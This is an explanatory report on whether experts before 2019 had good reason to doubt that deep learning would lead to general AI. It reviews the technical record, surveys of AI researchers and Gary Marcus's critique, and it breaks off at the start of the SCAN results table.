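# Reasonable doubt before 2019 that deep learning would lead to general AI

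## What was in dispute, and what had deep learning done by the end of 2018?

Deep learning builds AI systems by training neural networks with many layers. Engineers adjust a very large set of numbers, a little at a time, until the network makes fewer errors, rather than writing rules for the task. Today's leading AI systems all use deep learning. Its prospects looked far less certain in the 2000s and 2010s, and many researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI did little work on deep learning.

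One explanation for this neglect is that the researchers who worried about AI may have doubted, like many AI experts, that deep learning would lead to general AI, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The evidence for that doubt was good at the time. Another explanation is that these researchers theorized about AI as an ideal pursuer of goals, which drew them towards other problems. To assess the doubt, we need to know exactly what people doubted and what they had seen deep learning do.

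### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a simple function of the sum to the next layer. Training changes the network's parameters, nearly all of which are weights. A standard example, from Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, is a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is the brightness of every pixel, and its output is ten probabilities, one for each digit.

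Training starts from random weights. Suppose the engineers feed in a picture of a 2 and the network gives the answer "2" a probability p of only 0.1. A loss function turns this mistake into a number. A common choice is −ln p, which comes to about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. It begins with the last layer and moves backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to get the figures for each layer from those of the layer after it. Every weight w then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L:

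w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. After many steps on many pictures, the network usually gives a high probability to "2" when shown a 2 that was not in its training data, although nobody has written down what a 2 looks like. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986, but others had found the basic idea earlier.

The same procedure works for any task with a numerical measure of error, such as predicting a game score or the next word in a sentence.

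Scaling means improving a network with more computation, more data and more parameters while keeping the methods largely the same. In 1998 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of networks for images, described a document reader with seven layers and 60,000 parameters. Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with AlexNet, which had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Understanding AI finds few other architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s.

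### Four claims that the debate ran together

Arguments about deep learning and general AI often slid between four claims:

1. The contribution claim: deep learning will be a useful part of general AI.
2. The sufficiency claim: deep learning, with only incremental improvements, is enough for general AI.
3. The scaling hypothesis: scaling simple neural networks on varied data is the main thing needed, so that scaling alone is more or less sufficient.
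4. The timing claim: one or another of these will come true soon, say within twenty years.

A hypothetical engineer building a household robot in 2016 uses deep networks to interpret camera and microphone input because nothing else works as well, and she is confident that any future general AI will do the same. She also thinks that planning and causal reasoning require a mechanism that nobody has invented, that modifying present networks will never produce it, and that its invention is fifty years away. She accepts the contribution claim and rejects the other three. If asked whether deep learning "will lead to" general AI, she could honestly answer yes or no, which makes expert opinion hard to count.

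The scaling hypothesis is the strongest of these claims. It implies the sufficiency claim, which implies the contribution claim. But a reason to doubt the scaling hypothesis is not necessarily a reason to doubt the weaker claims. Even if size alone will never make networks reason, a modest change of design might. Timing is a separate question, since a person could have believed in 1995 that scaling would work but that computers would be too slow for it until 2060.

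Even a laboratory that bets on deep learning may reject the scaling hypothesis. The 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes a "weak" version of it to DeepMind, the London AI company. In this version, researchers must still find the right algorithms one by one, as if rebuilding a brain module by module, and can then enlarge each one. This is an outsider's reading of the company, but the position is coherent.

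### The record from 2008 to 2018

Around 2008 neural networks had a poor reputation. The Understanding AI article's author, then starting a graduate course at Princeton, came away from a lecture that autumn with the impression that they had become "a backwater". Many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of sorting data into classes. Methods that pool the votes of many decision trees also often beat neural networks in those years, according to *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying AI to Evolutionary Morphology*, a review for biologists.

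The networks did have some successes. Bell Labs put its digit recognition into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, and at one point LeCun's system read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But when he and others tried larger and more complex images, the results were disappointing. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues showed how to train deeper networks by preparing one layer at a time, and *An Introductory Review of Deep Learning for Prediction Models With Big Data* dates both a new wave of interest and the popularity of the term "deep learning" from that work. A well-informed sceptic in 2008 therefore knew that the technology could read digits, and that hopes for anything more had mostly gone unmet for some twenty years. Nobody could yet tell whether the method itself was at fault or whether the networks, datasets and computers were just too small. In 2009, according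 to Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two graduate students took a few months to match a speech-transcription system on which Microsoft had spent more than a decade.

An image-recognition contest in 2012 showed that an old neural network design, with enough data and computation, could beat specialised programs that experts had refined for years. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, had led the making of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, and ran a yearly competition on a part of it with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 with small gains. In 2012 AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 85 per cent of the images, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. Graphics chips had made its training hundreds of times faster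 than an ordinary processor would have. The result was not a pure test of scaling, since AlexNet also combined several newer techniques from Hinton's group. The network had learned only one skill, from more than a million hand-labelled pictures. Whether anything similar would work for acting, planning or language remained open.

Evidence about acting came a year later. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks at DeepMind to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. This was reinforcement learning: no one labels the right move, and the program has only a reward, here the change in the game score, which may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. The network estimates a quantity Q*(s, a), the greatest total reward that a player can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later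 rewards counting for less by a factor γ per step. This quantity obeys the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of an action now is the expected immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the situation s′ that follows. Training reduces the gap between the two sides of the equation. Successive frames of a game are similar, and learning from them in order can make the network unstable. The program therefore kept its million most recent frames in memory and trained on random samples of them.

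With the same architecture and settings for every game, the method beat earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this direct path from pixels to joystick moves as a major achievement. But there was some reason for caution, because an impressive result in one game had misled people before. Two decades earlier, TD-Gammon had reached superhuman play at backgammon by learning with a small neural network. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and Mnih and colleagues recall a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case. The Atari method was also clearly weak at games in which rewards are rare. In 2016, Hosu and Rebedea's *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* still treated *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private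 Eye* as among the hardest Atari games. Random exploration seldom found a reward in them, so Hosu and Rebedea made progress by starting the program from points that human players had already reached. Each network could also play only the game on which it had trained.

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was ahead, while a conventional search program explored the consequences. The networks learned first from human experts' games and then by playing against versions of themselves. They captured a kind of judgement that programmers had long failed to write down as rules. The match is uneven evidence for the four claims. It strongly supports the contribution claim,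 but a defender of hybrid systems could count it as a success for the hybrid approach, because the search was ordinary hand-written code.

DeepMind presented AlphaZero in December 2017. Given only the rules and no human games, this single algorithm learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, and it defeated a leading program in each. This weakened the objection that such systems depend on human examples. But AlphaZero still relied on search and needed a separate training run for each game. It also needed exact rules, which let it play millions of games without risk, and few tasks outside games have such rules.

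Progress on language came later. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design that relies on an operation called attention. To interpret a word, the network computes how much weight to give each of the other words and mixes in information from them in those proportions. Earlier designs mostly read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. On English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after much less training time. It also did well at parsing, the analysis of grammatical structure. At the time this was an advance in translation, and the results left open whether the design would work for language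 in general, let alone for reasoning.

In June 2018 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, published the first GPT, a transformer with about 117 million parameters. It learned to predict the next word in several thousand books, then received a short round of extra training for each task, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. It improved on the best published results on nine of the twelve datasets that OpenAI tried. In October Google presented BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words in a text and set new records on eleven language tasks. Both systems got most of their ability from unlabelled text, which avoided much of the labelling that the ImageNet approach required, but neither was reliable at a task without further training on labelled examples. Their high scores also left open whether they understood the text or had picked up statistical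 cues in the questions. Looking back in 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* described the first GPT as no more than "interestingly useful pretraining".

### Who the safety researchers were

The people said to have neglected deep learning were a small and mixed group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is mentioned most often. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its best-known programme, agent foundations, was mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide, and MIRI intended the results to hold for AI built by any method. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened a centre for AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Others worked inside the companies that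 were building deep learning systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written about the risks of AI for years, and his company had a safety team by the middle of the 2010s. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on the safety of trained systems. Christiano used the term "prosaic alignment" for making AI safe on the assumption that it comes from known methods such as deep learning. In 2017, researchers from the two companies together trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, using a person's choices between pairs of short video clips instead of a score.

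The claim that safety researchers neglected deep learning is true of some of them at some times. It fits MIRI, and the years before about 2015, much better than it fits DeepMind and OpenAI in 2017.

### The two explanations

According to the shared-doubt explanation, safety researchers neglected deep learning because they, like many experts, doubted that it would lead to general AI. The framing explanation is that they neglected it because they pictured AI as an ideal maximiser of a utility function.

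A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. An ideal maximiser works out the expected utility of each action a open to it, by weighting the utility U of each outcome o by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

A hypothetical delivery robot values a parcel on time at 10, a late parcel at 4 and a broken one at 0. The fast road gives a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 30 per cent chance of breakage, so its expected utility is 7. The slow road gives a 20 per cent chance of arriving on time and otherwise a late parcel, so its expected utility is 5.2, and the robot takes the fast road. If a broken parcel counts as −10, the fast road drops to 4 and the robot takes the slow one. The calculation is the same whether the robot gets its probabilities from a neural network, a set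 of rules or some method not yet known. A researcher can therefore study agents that maximise expected utility for years without a view on deep learning, and according to the framing explanation, this is how the neglect came about.

The picture of AI as a maximiser also appeared outside safety research. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which quickly became the standard one for undergraduates, took intelligent agents as its unifying theme and ranked them in a hierarchy with utility-based agents at the top. One of its 27 chapters was on neural networks. A student who learned AI from that book could have picked up both the idea of an ideal maximiser and a low estimate of neural networks, so the two explanations may be hard to separate in any one person's case. The picture is also logically compatible with deep learning. The Atari program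 of 2013 was a deep network, and except when it moved at random to explore, it chose whichever action had the highest estimated future reward.

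## Which routes to general AI did experts favour in surveys?

Surveys of AI experts before 2019 mostly covered when general AI would arrive, and few covered what kind of research would produce it. The main exception is a poll that the philosopher Vincent Müller ran with Nick Bostrom between November 2012 and May 2013. The timing is useful because the poll recorded expert opinion just after AlexNet's success with photographs and before DeepMind's results on Atari games.

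### The poll of 2012 and 2013

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They coined the term because existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions.

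The survey went to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. Forty-three replies came from people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of that group did no technical work, and many were critical of large claims about AI. Another 72 came from participants in two Oxford conferences on general AI, most of whom did technical work and wanted the field to pursue general AI directly. The remaining replies came from members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26) and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (29).

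In the first question, respondents chose "the research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI" from 17 options, and could tick as many as they liked. The published percentages fit a total of 169 replies rather than 170, so one person probably skipped the question. The head counts in this table are based on 169 replies.

| Approach | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
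| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 81 |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 71 |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 71 |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 67 |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | 63 |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | 60 |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | 59 |
| Other methods, currently completely unknown | 32.5% | 55 |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 49 |
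| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 49 |
| Other methods, known to at least one investigator | 23.7% | 40 |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 36 |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | 35 |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% | 30 |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | 23 |
| Robotics | 4.1% | 7 |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | 4 or 5 |

A cognitive architecture is a program that combines modules for memory, perception, planning and other abilities. Whole brain emulation means copying a biological brain in software.

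Cognitive science came first and neural networks fourth, but only 14 more people chose cognitive science. Four more ticks would have put neural networks level with second place. Even a random sample of this size would give each of the leading figures a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and this sample was not random. No option won a majority. Respondents ticked about 800 options in total, nearly five each, so most of them favoured several routes.

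Almost twice as many people chose neural networks as chose logic-based systems, the approach that had dominated much of AI's early history, so the poll is poor evidence that experts had written off neural networks. It suggests instead that experts had no favourite. Bostrom, one of the best-known safety researchers, had these figures by the middle of 2013, and anyone who divided research effort in proportion to them would have given neural networks a fair share.

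The poll also gives little evidence of whether experts thought deep learning would be enough for general AI, as opposed to contributing to it. An approach can contribute more than any other and still fall far short. The hypothetical robot engineer in the previous section would have ticked neural networks, and probably "currently completely unknown" as well.

Someone who believed the scaling hypothesis in 2013, that larger networks, faster chips and more data were the main things needed, would presumably have ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets. Only 60 of the 169 people ticked datasets, so at least 109, or nearly two thirds, did not tick all three. The published totals are consistent with far fewer than 60 having ticked all three, and even those who did might have thought that something else was necessary too.

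Müller and Bostrom did not put much weight on this question. They describe the list as an "eclectic mix" and write that the particular options "are not of much significance". They included it partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before giving dates. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured a particular approach expected HLMI sooner or later than others did, but they found no relevant correlation in this sample, including for neural networks.

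Some options also overlap. Neural networks have long been a topic within cognitive science and computational neuroscience, so a supporter of networks had reason to tick all three. Cognitive science did not come first because cognitive scientists voted for their own subject, since only 14 respondents gave psychology or cognitive science as their main discipline, while 107 gave computer science.

Some respondents seem to have read the questions loosely. Thirty ticked the statement that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven then ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing. These answers are hard to reconcile unless some of the thirty left the dates blank.

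The choice of respondents also matters, because about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The groups differed significantly only on whole brain emulation, which 46 per cent of the general-AI group and none of the most-cited authors chose. But only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so one person changes that group's result by more than three percentage points. The survey could easily have missed a moderate difference over neural networks between leading researchers and everyone else.

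People who thought the whole subject misguided may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them answered. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to show much, and the check concerned dates rather than approaches.

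### Doubt about any route

Many experts in the 2000s doubted that any method would lead to general AI. Müller and Bostrom reproduce unpublished survey results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

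Seven years later the typical answer was much less sceptical. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's poll gave HLMI an even chance of existing by 2040, and the median among the most-cited authors was 2050. The difference may be due more to the question and who was asked than to any change of mind. Doing most jobs as well as a typical person is a lower bar than simulating every aspect of human intelligence, and the largest group in the later poll was people committed to building general AI.

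The 2006 Dartmouth answers are less helpful for the shared-doubt explanation than they look. An expert who thinks that machines will never match human intelligence has no special reason to neglect neural networks in favour of some other path to it. Safety researchers did not share that doubt, because they thought general AI likely enough to spend their careers preparing for it. Any doubt they shared with other experts must have been the narrower one about whether deep learning would lead to general AI, and the Dartmouth answers do not separate that from doubt about general AI as a whole.

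### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

The largest survey of the period went to people much closer to deep learning. In May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her collaborators wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) replied. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), used a stricter definition of HLMI than Müller and Bostrom had, under which HLMI would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

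The average forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Respondents disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asia put the 50 per cent chance 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away.

The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. By their definitions, this should happen no later than HLMI, since machines that can do every task can do every job. Yet the average forecast gave it a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, 77 years longer than the forecast for HLMI.

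These dates don't show which route the respondents favoured. Suppose two researchers both answer 2061. One thinks present methods would already work with enough computing power, but that chips will take 45 years to become cheap enough. The other thinks present methods are a dead end and allows 45 years for somebody to find a replacement. The survey records the same answer for both, although they disagree about the scaling hypothesis. Grace and colleagues asked about dates, consequences, safety and the causes of progress, but not about which methods would lead to HLMI.

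The questions on the causes of progress come closest to this topic. AI Impacts, the forecasting group that ran the survey, gives a fuller account of the results in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made in the previous ten years under different conditions. If the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20, the median estimate among 64 people was 50 per cent less progress. The median was also 50 per cent, among 59 people, if algorithms had progressed half as much. It was 40 per cent for halving the effort put into larger and more available training datasets, 40 per cent for halving the funding, and 30 per cent for halving the number of researchers.

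These machine-learning researchers therefore gave cheaper computing about as much credit as better algorithms for the progress they had seen, and gave data nearly as much. That lends some support to scaling, but the comparison is rough, because nobody knows whether getting a factor of 5 instead of a factor of 20 is as large a loss as losing half of a decade's ideas. The question was also about past progress. A researcher can give hardware half the credit for better image recognition and still think that no amount of hardware will produce a machine that reasons.

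The survey's organisers also asked how far public worries about AI risk came from misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Of the 74 people who described one, 13 wrote that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Nine mentioned the distance from general or open-ended abilities, and ten thought that people overrate the state of the art in other ways. Two said the opposite, that people overestimate the distance to strong AI. Some answers fall into more than one category, so the counts can't be added to give a total number of sceptics, and the question invited people to correct the public. Even so, far more of these unprompted remarks from people in the field in 2016 were cautious about AI's progress than optimistic.

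Despite that caution, respondents were quite optimistic about particular skills. They considered 32 achievements, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a school essay, and gave 20 of them at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Sixty-seven per cent thought progress in machine learning had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10 per cent thought the reverse. Many respondents evidently expected rapid gains on individual tasks but a long wait before machines could do everything.

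### What builders of general AI were working on

Another way to find out which routes experts favoured is to look at what they built. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group concerned with threats to humanity, tried to list every active project that aimed at general AI. Its first survey, in 2017, identified 45. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) identified 72 and, after a wider search, raised the 2017 figure to 70.

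The institute designed these surveys to answer policy questions. Fitzgerald and colleagues classify each project by seven attributes, including its country, size, military connections and attitude to safety. Technical method is not one of them, so the surveys don't show how many projects used deep learning rather than other methods.

The list includes Soar and ACT-R, two long-running cognitive architectures, and Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements. People with a serious interest in general AI were still pursuing the older routes well after AlphaGo. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-modelling projects in Lausanne, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain.

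Counting projects would be misleading in any case, because the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. A university group of five people counts as one project, and so does DeepMind. Such a count makes the field in 2020 look varied, with many small groups following their own designs, but two of the biggest efforts in the world by staff were companies that relied heavily on deep learning. A safety researcher who wanted to know how people were trying to build general AI could therefore have reached quite different answers by counting staff instead of projects.

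### Twenty-five interviews about the limits of deep learning

The most detailed evidence on why experts held their views comes from interviews that one researcher conducted with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. She asked each expert about the limits of deep learning as a way to reach HLMI. In these interviews, HLMI meant a system, or a collection of systems, that performs like average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. Unlike Grace and colleagues' definition, this one did not include cost.

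The group included eight machine-learning researchers and seven other computer scientists, most of them specialists in some area of AI. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Seven were professors and three were doctoral students. Each conversation lasted 30 to 60 minutes and included questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do, and whether success at image recognition shows that a network understands concepts.

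The interviewer chose people to collect as many different arguments as possible, so the number who held each view doesn't show how common it was among experts. She preferred experts who lived nearby or already knew the idea of HLMI, and most of those she interviewed worked around London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Those places were centres of AI safety research, and people there were probably more used to discussing general AI than the average computer scientist. The interviews took place just after the period this report covers, but before OpenAI released GPT-3, its much larger language model, in mid-2020.

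All 25 experts thought deep learning was useful. Between them they named 40 limitations, ranging from weaknesses in handling grammar to the lack of conscious perception. Some of these overlap, and no single expert endorsed them all. Some apply to AI research in general, and researchers were already working on many of them.

The interviewer then looked for matters that both optimists and pessimists used to support their opposing conclusions. She found five:

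- whether networks form abstract concepts;
- whether the way they generalise to new examples is encouraging;
- whether they can build explanatory models of cause and effect, and whether they need to;
- whether long-term planning will emerge from training in complex enough environments;
- whether a system must learn by acting on the real world, and whether deep learning can support this.

On each of these points, the experts drew different conclusions from much the same results, and nobody yet had an experiment that would settle the matter.

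Optimists were impressed by how well trained networks handled new examples without rules taken from human experts. They pointed out how much recent progress had come from more data and computing power, and thought that new skills, such as reasoning, might appear as systems grew. They found it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries, and that general AI would need only trial and error and modest improvements. This is close to the sufficiency claim. But one of the more optimistic experts was confident in existing techniques only if they received as much computation as evolution had used, far more than any computer of the time could provide. Someone with that view could accept that deep learning was enough in principle and still think the claim would have little practical interest for decades.

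Pessimists thought that essential ideas were missing. They often drew on what is known about animal and human minds, and doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce language, reasoning or abstract thought. Some thought scaling was too expensive or inefficient, even if it might work in principle. Pessimists also suspected that deep learning had already solved the problems that suited it best, clearly defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, and that its past record was therefore a weak guide to its future.

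Few experts took a firm position for or against. Most spread their credence over several routes and differed in how much they gave to each. Both sides claimed to be the more modest. An optimist argued that anyone who gave HLMI only a 0.1 per cent chance within ten years was far too sure that all the more hopeful views of progress were wrong. A pessimist could answer that nobody fully understood the method, or understood intelligence well enough to expect the method to produce it.

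A safety researcher who "doubted deep learning" might have given it a 2 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of leading to general AI. Ignoring the method makes some sense at 2 per cent but is much harder to justify at 40. This probability would be the most useful figure for judging these researchers, but neither the interviews nor the surveys before 2019 provide a typical value.

### Later surveys that asked about scaling directly

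Researchers began to poll their colleagues on scaling itself only after large language models had made it a common subject of debate. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and some months before ChatGPT.

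Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. The statement is demanding, since one important exception would make it false, but it also allows the rest of the century for computers to improve. It covers only language, but general AI would presumably have to handle language too, so most people who rejected the statement should also have rejected the stronger claim that scaling is enough for general AI.

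Many more of the same people, 57 per cent, agreed with the weaker claim that recent developments in large-scale machine learning were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Only 17 per cent had agreed that the technology was sufficient. Either figure alone could mislead, because the lower one could suggest that experts dismissed large models and the higher one that they were excited about them.

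Many respondents who rejected scaling did not accept the critics' usual alternatives either. About half of all respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 per cent agreed that strong built-in assumptions designed by experts would be. Since 83 per cent had rejected the statement on scaling, at least roughly a third thought that existing techniques would fall short but did not think that designers would have to build in such assumptions. Presumably many of them expected new learning methods to fill the gap.

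Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in their field would answer. The average guess was that 47 per cent would agree with the statement on scaling, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. Perhaps enthusiasts for scaling were louder, or their results were more visible. Researchers could also have misjudged opinion in their field in 2014, in either direction. A safety researcher's memory that "everyone" doubted neural networks at that time is better evidence of what people around them were saying than of what most experts believed.

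The sample has weaknesses. Of the 6,323 researchers in the target group, 327, or about 5 per cent, responded. Americans were 58 per cent of the respondents but 35 per cent of the members of the field's main professional association, and many people had heard about the survey on Twitter. But the sample would have to be extremely biased to show 17 per cent support for scaling if a majority of researchers supported it.

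This result is the best statistical evidence that doubt was common before 2019, though it is indirect. By 2022 researchers had seen GPT-3 write fluent text and learn simple tasks from a few examples, yet five in six still rejected the statement on scaling. It would be surprising if more had accepted it in 2015, when no such system existed. The inference is not certain. Some may have turned against scaling because it had become so prominent, and hardly anyone had reason to form an opinion on it when the largest networks were thousands of times smaller.

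The doubt also persisted among AI researchers more widely. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research together with a survey of 475 people. About two thirds of them worked mainly in universities and a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question about scaling up current AI approaches, 76 per cent thought it unlikely to produce AGI. The news site The Decoder ran the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, although the question covered all current approaches and not just language models.

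The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which parts to answer, so fewer people were behind any one result. Slightly more than 55 per cent, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8 per cent estimated that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. "Half" is hard to interpret, since experts could argue for a long time about what percentage of AlphaGo, with its hand-written search, was symbolic. The result shows that many respondents believed networks need help with reasoning, but it doesn't show how much help they thought was needed.

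*New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), an article in the trade publication RTInsights, attributes to the AAAI survey the more dramatic finding that 84 per cent of AI professionals think neural networks alone are insufficient for AGI. The article doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of people who answered it. The wording matters because a respondent who thinks AGI needs a neural network plus a calculator and a search engine could agree that networks alone are insufficient, which is a much milder doubt than believing deep learning is the wrong route.

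## Did deep learning need too much data and generalise too narrowly?

Doubt about deep learning was common, but a common doubt can still rest on poor reasons. The fullest case for it before 2019 came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had also founded a machine-learning company. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, listed ten concerns about deep learning as it then stood:

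1. It needs very large amounts of data.
2. Its solutions are shallow and transfer poorly to new situations.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference.
5. People cannot easily see how it reaches its answers.
6. It does not combine well with existing knowledge.
7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation.
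8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. Its answers are good approximations that nobody can fully trust.
10. Engineers find it hard to build reliable systems with it.

Marcus wrote, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning", and called it one tool among many. He concluded that researchers would have to supplement it with other techniques to reach general AI. He suggested exploring learning without labels, especially how children set themselves tasks, and hybrids that join neural networks to symbolic programs with explicit variables and rules. He also wanted harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any video, and more ideas from human psychology.

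Marcus therefore accepted that deep learning would contribute to general AI but rejected the claim that it would be sufficient. However, it is hard to distinguish improving deep learning from supplementing it with something else. For example, one of the tentative hybrids he named, the differentiable neural computer, is a neural network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. Backpropagation trains the whole system, so someone who believed deep learning was sufficient could call it deep learning with a modest design change.

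He also conceded that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". His case depends on real data falling short of what a network needs.

### Why a network may fail outside its examples

Marcus traced many of his concerns to networks' difficulty with extrapolation. Networks do well on new cases that lie between their training examples (interpolation) but badly on cases that lie beyond them (extrapolation).

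He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output the same number they were given. Each binary digit had its own input unit and output unit, so the number 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. All the training examples were even. The networks learned to copy them and could also copy some unseen even numbers, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network output 14.

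The failure follows from the training rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the input it carries. In an even binary number the ones digit is always 0, so the weights leading from that input unit never moved from their random starting values. Meanwhile, every example trained the output unit for the ones digit to stay off. Marcus found that adding units or layers did not help.

But the training examples fit "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" equally well. A person picks the first rule because she expects all the digits to behave alike. The network had no such assumption built in, though engineers can sometimes add one. Convolution, the technique behind LeCun's image networks, applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so a network that learns to detect a pattern in one corner can also detect it in the others. Marcus agreed that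 convolution solves this kind of problem for images, but he saw no general solution.

Generalising from few examples matters for general AI because most intellectual work involves cases that nobody has recorded. Suppose an office tells its AI assistant that late invoices are now called "greys". The assistant should immediately be able to act on "list the greys over £500". If it needs hundreds of labelled examples for each new word, it cannot do the job, however well it handles ordinary invoices. More data helps only up to a point, because 1,000 verbs, 1,000 objects and 100 qualifiers can be combined into 100 million instructions.

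A believer in scaling could reply that if the training data were varied enough, very little would fall outside the network's range. In January 2018 nobody had trained a network on data nearly that varied.

### The SCAN test

The cleanest evidence for Marcus's argument came from an experiment on following simple commands in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). The paper introduced a small language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump" means JUMP, "jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "turn left twice" means LTURN LTURN. Anyone who knows the words and the rules for combining them can work out every command.

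Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. Networks of this kind were the state of the art in machine translation. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, ran each one five times, and tested them on commands left out of the training data.

| What was new in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
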